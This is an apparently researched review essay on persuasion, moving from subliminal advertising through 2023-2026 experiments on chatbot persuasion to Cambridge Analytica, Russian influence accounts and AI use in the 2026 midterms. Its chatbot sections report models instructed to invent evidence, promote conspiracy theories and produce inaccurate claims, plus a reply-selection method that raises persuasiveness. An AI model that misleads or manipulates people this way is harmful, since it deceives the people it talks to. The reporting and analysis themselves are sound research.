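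Their evidence on behaviour came from a handful of experiments. In one, hidden words such as "cutthroat" made people play a game more competitively, but only if they were already competitive. In another, by John Bargh and colleagues, a computer flashed hidden photographs of Black or white faces during a boring task, then pretended to have lost the participant's work. Judges who watched the reactions on video, without knowing which faces had appeared, saw more hostility in people who had been shown Black faces.

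A 2007 textbook reprinted the articles by Pratkanis and by Epley and colleagues as opposing answers to the question *Is subliminal persuasion a myth?* (Pratkanis, Epley and colleagues, 2007). The two sides were closer than this suggests, and disagreed mainly about how much to trust a few surprising experiments on behaviour. Epley and colleagues offered no conclusion about whether subliminal advertising works. They admitted that their evidence fell "short of extraordinary", and that the effects might be "hot-house products" of laboratories where everyone sits at the right distance and looks at the right spot.

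Later results have favoured Pratkanis on this point. Epley and colleagues had also cited Bargh's best-known study, in which people who worked with words about old age then walked more slowly to the lift. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues in Brussels repeated it with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors and found no slowing. In a second experiment the slowing appeared when the experimenters had been led to expect it. Other well-known findings about priming and behaviour also failed to replicate in the following years.

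The words about old age were visible, so this failure doesn't directly refute claims about subliminal influence, but it does make them harder to believe. If words that people can read don't reliably change how they walk, there is little reason to expect more from hidden words. Bargh's experiment with hidden faces also came from the same 1996 paper as the walking study.

The evidence from simpler experiments on perception is stronger. These experiments measure many quick responses from each person, and the expected effect follows the prime immediately. By the time Greenwald published his method, a psychologist at Purdue University had independently reproduced it. Epley and colleagues were therefore right that subliminal effects on perception exist.

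### What "debunked" means here

Vicary's claim that subliminal advertising had a large effect on an ordinary cinema audience has been debunked. Later experiments did find some subliminal influence, though, and its size can be roughly estimated.

A hidden word can make a rushed answer slightly faster or more error-prone, but the effect lasts only about a tenth of a second. Repeatedly flashing a hidden, meaningless shape can increase how often people prefer it to another such shape from 50% to 60%. In 1994, Brannon and Brock found no evidence that any such effect lasts longer than a few minutes. In the later drink experiments, people also chose almost immediately after the exposure.

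Subliminal messages may have no effect on which real products people choose. If there is an effect, it probably occurs only in people who already want that kind of product, like the brand but don't buy it regularly, and haven't been warned. The two replications make an effect as large as the original 50 points very unlikely under those conditions, but they can't exclude one of five or ten. Stroebe thinks a hidden television advertisement is unlikely to affect anyone's shopping days later.

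Even the effect found in the original Dutch study would have sold few extra drinks in a cinema. Suppose 1,000 people watch a film with a hidden drink brand. If 300 are thirsty, and a fifth of those like the brand but don't regularly buy it, 60 people are open to the message. Most will stay in their seats until the film ends. If six of them go to the counter within a few minutes, an effect of 50 percentage points would sell three extra drinks.

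## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have tested how well chatbots can change people's opinions by arguing openly for something, such as a tax or a candidate. Unlike subliminal messages, which were supposed to work because people couldn't see them, these arguments are visible and people can answer back. The experiments have been much larger and better controlled than any on the methods behind earlier scares about hidden persuasion. Researchers have found that a chatbot can shift people's stated opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale in about ten minutes, and that the leading models of early 2026 did this better than expert humans. Most of the shift is gone within months.

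### How the experiments work

Nearly all the experiments follow the same steps. Participants, usually recruited through a website that pays people to answer surveys, rate how far they agree with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group, which may chat with an AI about something nonpolitical. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Some researchers ask a third time weeks or months later.

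The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation. An effect of 10 points could mean that the chatbot moved everyone by 10 points or moved a fifth of the people by 50.

Some researchers use no control group and randomly assign each participant to a chatbot that argues for one side or the other. If a news story makes everyone warm to a candidate, it affects both groups equally, so any gap between them still comes from the chatbots.

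### Level with humans until about 2025

Early experiments mostly found AI and people about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 analysis by Huang and Wang, who combined 121 randomised experiments involving 53,977 people. AI did as well as humans at changing people's attitudes and behaviour, but worse at changing their intentions. Few of those experiments are likely to have used anything like a modern chatbot.

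*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only studies that directly compared human persuaders with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Seven studies qualified, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the 0.2 that researchers usually call small, and could easily have been due to chance.

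The studies' results varied more than chance would explain, so this average hides some real differences. Seven of the 12 comparisons tested a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the search for studies ended in May 2025. The finding of parity probably holds for these older systems but is a poor guide to later ones.

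### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest study so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the effect comes from by having 19 models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. Their paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, reports 76,977 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number at more than 42,000, perhaps because many people took part more than once.

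The models ranged from versions of Qwen and Llama, some small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

In the British experiments, participants who read a 200-word message by an AI moved by about 7 points, and those who talked with the same model moved by about 10. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages in two American studies. The British experiments deserve more weight on this point because they were much larger, and a difference of three points is easy to miss in a small sample.

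The researchers also compared models, training methods and instructions.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
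| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the older GPT-4o achieved. Anyone with modest resources could probably do the same, so restricting the biggest companies' models would not be enough to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

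Personal information helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases also age, party and other details, but no method added more than one point. Earlier, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no detectable gain from tailoring GPT-4's messages to individuals. A chatbot can already respond to whatever a person writes in a conversation, so having personal details beforehand may add little. Raymond Bauer's reassurance in 1958 depended on persuaders addressing a crowd and being unable to respond to each person.

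The instruction to use facts also worked better than more psychological methods, contrary to what Ernest Dichter would have expected. Telling the model to draw out people's own views first, or to appeal to their moral values, worked worse than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain much of this by information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The instructions were assigned at random, so this is better evidence than an ordinary correlation. However, an instruction to use facts may also change the length and tone of the replies, so the result doesn't quite prove that the claims caused the extra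 persuasion.

### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 of the claims and rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the most persuasive models and instructions produced more errors. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

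The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations in which they expected the combination of model, training and instructions to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and people who had initially disagreed by 26.5. The AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model pushed to give more facts runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material. The team also told one model to make facts up, and it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

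### Voters in three countries

People may hold firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about a policy, so David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the American election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. They published the results in *Nature*. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The researchers told the models to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge what the voter thought.

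In an experiment with 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The American effect may have been smaller because nearly all Americans had already spent years forming an opinion of Trump.

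The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. About one in 25 Americans switched, as did about one in ten Canadians and Poles. Rand warned that people might not vote as they intend, and the Americans still had two months of campaign ahead.

This study also tested the role of facts more directly. When the researchers stopped a model from using any, it became far less persuasive. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. As in the British experiments, most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones. Rand thought this probably came from their training data, in which case a campaign could mislead voters without intending to.

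### Debaters and canvassers against AI

None of this shows whether a good human persuader would have done better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The AI persuaders were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text and didn't learn whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

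The tournament winners, canvassers and debaters had good reason to try hard, because they could win prizes of up to £1,000. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policies they expected to argue best.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
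| Ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they improved by only about one point, which could have been luck. No individual in any group did reliably better than the AI.

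The AI's most obvious advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers slowed the AI to human speed and told it to write human-length messages. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The AI lost its lead at human speed, which suggests that it had not won through some special insight into people. However, the experiment changed the length and delay of its replies together. Participants rated the slowed AI lower for enjoyment as well as for the strength of its arguments, so some of the loss may have come from the tedium of waiting. The slowed AI still did as well as the best-prepared humans in the study.

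The rules slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep them from using AI-written text, and the humans couldn't type while waiting for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send much more text. If the AI led because it sent more text, such a worker might close part of the gap, although finding the right paragraph would still take longer than a second.

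The comparison also covers only text between strangers. Canvassers presumably do much of their work face to face, where a smile or a pause may help, and people may listen more to a friend or their doctor than to a stranger.

### Real money for Save the Children

Changing people's opinions and getting them to act can be quite different tasks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could get people to take actions such as signing petitions and donating money. But conversations dense with information, which had worked so well at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

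For the last of the experiments pitting chatbots against experts, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves.

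Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and Claude raised an extra 21.3p. More people gave after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated more. The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, so "three times as effective" is a rough figure. Claude's lead of 14.7p is much more certain.

This is better evidence than a rating on a scale, because the participants gave up money they could have kept. But the most anyone could lose was a pound they had only just received, and the same ratio may not hold for a monthly donation from somebody's salary. When the researchers gave people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

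### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Earlier experiments had shown that a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could also persuade people to believe them. The 3,996 American participants each named a theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In most of the experiments, the AI was allowed to invent evidence.

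In the first experiment, with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place had about the same effect. One participant began 49% sure that the government was spreading chemicals from aeroplanes to control behaviour, and was 99% sure after the conversation. A second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, lowered this to 10%.

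The correction worked well on average too. In the first experiment, it left people about six points less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start. But it came immediately and drew on the full text of the misleading conversation. Someone misled in ordinary life would be unlikely to get a correction like that, and the experiment can't show how well it would work a month later.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory worked as well as before, but arguing for one now raised belief by only 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes began collecting true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In other conversations it used true facts misleadingly, stressing the suspicious ones and leaving out the context.

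Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro all argued for conspiracy theories and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to do so and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude raised belief the most, though only 41% of its supporting claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. This is further evidence that a chatbot can be the most persuasive without making the most false claims.

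Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Grok or Gemini was told to argue in favour, the proportion rose by less than 10 points, and none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. GPT-5.2 had the same instructions but mostly argued against the theories, and the proportion fell by 21 points. The posts were only an exercise, because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories.

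### How much survives outside the experiment

About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month, according to The Star. In the British experiments of 2025, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with experts. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

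A two-point effect after most of a year is impressive for a single chat of about 14 minutes, but it is much smaller than the headline figure. The decline would matter little to a campaign that reached voters in the last week before an election. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered to please them. This probably explains only a small part of the results. People talking to a debater could guess the purpose about as easily as people talking to an AI, yet the AI persuaded people more. The donors gave up money, and few people would remember to please the researchers ten months later. But the two points that remained by then don't show how much of the original 12.9-point change was genuine.

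If participants were trying to please, telling them outright that the chatbot was meant to persuade them should have made it more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this with 1,500 people in Britain, using the most effective instructions from the 2025 study. Disclosing the purpose made the chatbot less persuasive.

A more serious problem is that participants were paid about £12 an hour to discuss policy with a chatbot, and people in ordinary life are not. In the British experiments a conversation with GPT-4o had 41% more effect than a written message, so a campaign would gain by using conversations instead of messages only if they reached at least 71% as many people (1 divided by 1.41). If 10,000 people read a message that moves each of them by 7 points, but only 500 would chat for long enough to move by 10, the message produces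 70,000 points of change in total and the chatbot 5,000.

Simon makes a similar argument and thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than you would expect from the price of generating a chatbot's text.

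### When many facts become manipulation

Much of what these chatbots did looks like rational persuasion. They gave reasons, and people could question them or leave. Participants in the *Nature* study knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them.

The false claims are harder to defend. People can reject a bad argument only after noticing its flaws, and in the 2026 experiments they mostly didn't notice. Whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A chatbot that knowingly invents evidence is manipulating people on any definition that includes deception. Listeners are also misled when a model makes mistakes because somebody told it to produce more facts, though philosophers could argue about whether that counts as manipulation.

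It is harder to judge whether a flood of true facts is manipulative, because that depends on why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about. Both would be legitimate ways to change someone's mind. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. Persuading them this way would exploit a mental shortcut, even if every claim were true. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish these explanations with their data. An experiment could test for the shortcut by adding true but irrelevant facts to some conversations. If these persuaded people as well as relevant facts did, the shortcut would be the better explanation.

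Speed may add to the problem, since people who receive nearly 300 words at once have little time to think of objections. But opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'.

The effect of disclosure suggests that people are less wary when they aren't thinking about a chatbot's purpose. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a short general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. But a warning could make people dismiss good arguments along with bad ones. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the warning made people better at telling true claims from false ones or just harder to persuade of anything.

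## Claims of manipulated elections, from Cambridge Analytica to the 2026 midterms

The chatbot experiments compared people who had talked to a persuasive AI with a control group, but a real election happens only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone without a particular advertisement or set of fake accounts. A consultant can therefore take credit for a victory, and a losing party can blame its defeat on manipulation, with little risk of being proved wrong.

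### What Cambridge Analytica sold

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand name of SCL, a British group of companies that worked for American political campaigns. It offered psychological targeting, which means estimating a voter's personality from personal data and choosing an advertisement to suit it. A gun-rights campaign might show anxious voters a burglar, and show voters who value tradition a father teaching his son to hunt. In its marketing material, the company promised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans".

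Much of the personality data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used his Facebook app, which gave them a personality quiz and recorded the pages they had "liked". Facebook also let the app collect data about users' friends, unless the friends had restricted this. Facebook later estimated that the app had reached up to 87 million people. Kogan used the likes to predict the personalities of people who had never taken the quiz. In June 2014 his company agreed to sell the results to SCL, which eventually received data on about 30 million American voters.

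The story became a scandal in March 2018, and many people concluded that the company had helped decide the 2016 presidential election and Britain's vote to leave the European Union. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), Britain's data protection regulator, reported its final findings in a letter to Parliament, after an investigation that covered 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents.

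The ICO thought the figure of 5,000 data points per person might be an exaggeration, and the files it listed from September 2015 support this. The largest covered 160 million people. Someone who appeared in every file would have had about 4,100 data points, nearly all of them from voter records, consumer data and Facebook likes, and ten from psychological inventories. The list is incomplete, so the true total may have been higher, but any campaign could have bought most of the data.

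SCL's methods were also fairly ordinary, relying mainly on free, widely available software to find patterns in the data. Its models had some success with people whose data had helped to train them, but the ICO thought the models were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some SCL staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company was telling the public.

Even if the company had predicted personalities well, its matched advertisements would also have had to work better than ordinary ones. Suppose a matched advertisement wins one extra vote per 100 people when the prediction is right and loses one when it is wrong. If the company gets 60% of personalities right, it gains 0.6 votes per 100 people and loses 0.4, for a net gain of 0.2. The ICO's letter describes no test of whether the company's advertisements changed any votes. In the later British experiments with chatbots,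 giving the AI personal information about people added less than half a point to its effect.

The misuse of data was still real. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, a court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for ignoring the regulator's order, and its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running a company for seven years. None of these penalties required proof that anyone had voted differently. Data protection law covers how companies get and use personal information, and taking it from millions of people without their consent is wrong even if the buyer can't do much with it.

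The ICO found that SCL had made some early enquiries about the data of UKIP, a pro-Brexit party, but had not otherwise been involved in the referendum campaign. Kogan's data couldn't have been used there because it covered American voters. The ICO suspected that some of it had been used in the 2016 presidential election, but couldn't determine which data had been used in which part of a campaign. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed.

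A former member of the parliamentary committee that had questioned the ICO argued in Byline Times (2020) that the letter was too narrow. It left out, for example, a Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African-Americans from voting. The objection is fair because people who are discouraged from voting may not have changed their opinion of either candidate. Even if targeted advertisements rarely change minds, they might still keep people at home.

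### What campaigns achieve when someone measures

Researchers have also run randomised field experiments on real campaigning, such as visits, calls and leaflets. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine new experiments they ran with Working America, a canvassing organisation, also showed an average effect of zero. Lazarsfeld's group had reached a similar conclusion in Erie County in 1940, on weaker evidence.

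Researchers found that campaigns could change votes in two rare cases. One was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. The other was when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

The work on persuadable voters is the closest thing here to what Cambridge Analytica promised. Working America ran early experiments to see which kinds of voters changed their minds, then sent its canvassers to more people like them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing people by polls, experience and intuition. Targeting can therefore be valuable, but here it depended on seeing who had responded to a real conversation, not on guessing at personality traits such as neuroticism.

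*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examines 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns tested on an online platform in 2018 and 2020, with more than 500,000 respondents. The archive includes the failures, which researchers and companies often leave unpublished. Some advertisements worked better than others, by small but useful amounts. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were little help in predicting which ones.

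Testing therefore gives rich campaigns an extra advantage. If a test finds an advertisement 20% better than average, a campaign spending $10 million gets the equivalent of $2 million of extra advertising. A campaign spending $50,000 gets only $10,000 worth, which may not cover the cost of the test.

### Russian accounts in 2016

Foreign governments' attempts to influence voters caused similar alarm after 2016. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, had run social media accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian material over two years.

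In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) looked at how many of these posts reached particular people. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and could see what appeared in their feeds. They estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts.

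Most of those people saw very few Russian posts. One per cent of the users, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Strong Republicans got roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, and most of those Republicans presumably supported Trump already.

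The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes. Their best estimate was that the posts had lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. Even a gain of 0.78 points would have been unlikely to decide the election. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so that gain among its users is about 0.16 points among all voters. Each voter who switches candidates changes the gap between them by two votes, so the effect on the gap is about 0.33 points. Clinton needed to close a gap of at least 0.77 points, Trump's margin in Wisconsin, to win the presidency.

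This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned the posts at random, and the results depend heavily on a few people who saw many of them. It also covers only Twitter, so it can't show what happened on Facebook or what effect the Russian hacking of Democratic emails had. Eady and colleagues add that an operation that changed no votes might still succeed by provoking a reaction. If people come to believe that foreigners can easily control elections, they may stop trusting election results.

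### Foreign operations with AI

Language models should make such operations cheaper, since one person can now write thousands of posts in fluent English. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the covert operations it has caught using ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay published two weeks after the American midterms, calls them "hilariously ineffective". None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because hardly anybody else was replying.

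The scale doesn't measure persuasion, but posts that few people see can't persuade many. The larger problem is that OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. An operation that ran a freely available model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records, and successful operations may be better at hiding. The first report also describes the models of 2024, which were much less persuasive than those of 2026.

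Tadepalli's evidence from social media is more anecdotal. An organisation called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anybody's mind. He may be right, but people's impressions are a poor guide here, because someone who reads the same opinion from 50 apparent strangers might start to think it is common without remembering any of the posts.

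### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

PolitiFact reports that 16 American states had passed laws on AI in campaigns by the 2024 elections. By 2026, at least 29 had banned or restricted AI in campaign advertisements, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The article also cites a March survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

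Campaigns certainly used AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, and that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The multiple is less dramatic than it sounds, because it implies that campaigns spent only about $62,000 in 2024. The $187 million also paid for showing the advertisements, which costs the same however a campaign makes them.

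James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Texas Senate race in November, was one of the most frequent targets of deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of a person. By late June, Facebook had shown users a group of AI advertisements about him roughly 1.4 million times, according to PolitiFact.

Republicans lost badly in much of the country, and some of their strategists said afterwards that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had many things left to try (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). That conclusion is convenient for people who sell campaign advertising, but it could also be true.

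There is reason to think AI did not make the advertisements more persuasive. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a test in which 3,000 American consumers watched ten advertisements made by people and ten made with AI. The AI ones scored about 14% lower on short-term effectiveness, although only a quarter of viewers could identify them with some confidence. The advertisements were for brands, and with only ten of each kind, a few bad ones could have lowered the AI average.

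Some researchers had also warned before the election that AI could put voters off. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people on both the right and the left distrust AI. She thought the Texas Republican Ken Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes in his advertisement on their own.

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that a fake video can still affect people emotionally after they recognise it as fake. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, was less worried about people being fooled than about politicians dismissing genuine recordings as deepfakes. Counting the votes that AI advertisements changed would not measure that harm.

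### Why the results are a poor test

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had been changing minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they did most of the AI advertising. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This would be good evidence against an enormous effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Polls often miss by a few points because some kinds of voters are less willing to answer them. The advertisements about Talarico were also running by June, so polls taken in the autumn could already have reflected any effect they had had by then. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements.

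Even on a generous estimate, a polling error could easily hide the effect. If AI advertisements persuaded one voter for every $100, the figure one study gives for traditional campaigning, the $187 million would have persuaded about 1.9 million people. That is less than 2% of the more than 100 million who voted in each of the two previous midterms. If all of them had switched to the Republicans, a four-point polling error in the other direction could still have hidden the change.

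Cambridge Analytica worked for the Trump campaign in 2016, but Trump's victory doesn't show that its methods won him the election. Far too many other things affect how people vote. For the same reason, the Republican defeat in 2026 doesn't show that AI advertisements failed.

### A million text messages

Text messages are the closest campaigns have come to the chatbot conversations that worked so well in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Once a campaign has given a chatbot approved material and instructions, the chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use it to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds.

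A person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Most voters don't reply. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters responded to the chatbot, and 10 to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more, according to CBS News, as cited by Tadepalli.

| Who sent the texts | Number sent or people texted | Replies | Reply rate |
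|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign that Tadepalli cites | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |
| Defend Our Courts, in a Wisconsin court election | More than 1.1 million people | More than 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, from its totals | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | About 1% |
| Vector Political, by its own estimate | Not given | Not given | 5 to 10% |
| A client of the company Akillion | Nearly 71,000 texts | Not given | 2% |

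The Wisconsin numbers come from Wisconsin Public Radio, and the numbers for Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting, come from NPR. Vector's two rates may both be correct. If it sent each voter five texts on average, its 2.5 million texts went to 500,000 people, and 25,000 conversations would mean 5% of them replied.

Akillion's 2% figure comes from an announcement by its partner Subtext, which calls it well above the industry's usual rate. Subtext also reports that nearly 14% of the people who engaged became donors, making 115 contributions. If each donor gave once, about 820 people engaged, or 1.2% of the texts. Perhaps the 2% includes people who replied only to stop the messages. The lower rates in the table therefore look more realistic, and 1.7% may be slightly too high.

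At that rate, a campaign that texts 1,000,000 people would receive 17,000 replies, and 1,700 to 3,400 of those people would stay for a long conversation. If one in 20 of them changed their vote, the campaign would gain 85 to 170 votes. The one in 20 is an assumption, but it is close to the result of the experiment before the 2024 election, in which about one in 25 Americans changed how they said they would vote.

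The estimate leaves out the 13,600 to 15,300 people who would reply but leave within an hour. These shorter exchanges may matter too, since people in the British experiments talked to the chatbot for only nine minutes on average. If one in 100 of this group changed their vote, the total would rise to between 238 and 306. An hour of texting may also amount to only a few short messages sent while the voter cooks dinner.

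On the other hand, people who choose to chat with a candidate's bot may already support the candidate or may want to argue, and neither group is very likely to switch. Few campaigns could text this many people in one race, because a House district has only about 760,000 residents, including children.

A campaign could measure the effect reliably by randomly splitting the people who reply into two groups. Half would get the chatbot that argues for the candidate, and the other half would get one that only explains where and when to vote. If all 17,000 answered a survey afterwards, chance would typically move the difference between the groups by less than one percentage point, so an effect of three points would be clear. In practice, many people would ignore the survey, just as many ignore the texts.

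### What attention costs

Low reply rates like these fit Felix Simon's view that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI, thinks that changing an opinion someone already holds is harder still. He expects both difficulties to limit the helpful uses of AI persuasion as well as the harmful ones. For example, a chatbot that is very good at persuading people to quit smoking has no effect on smokers who won't open it.

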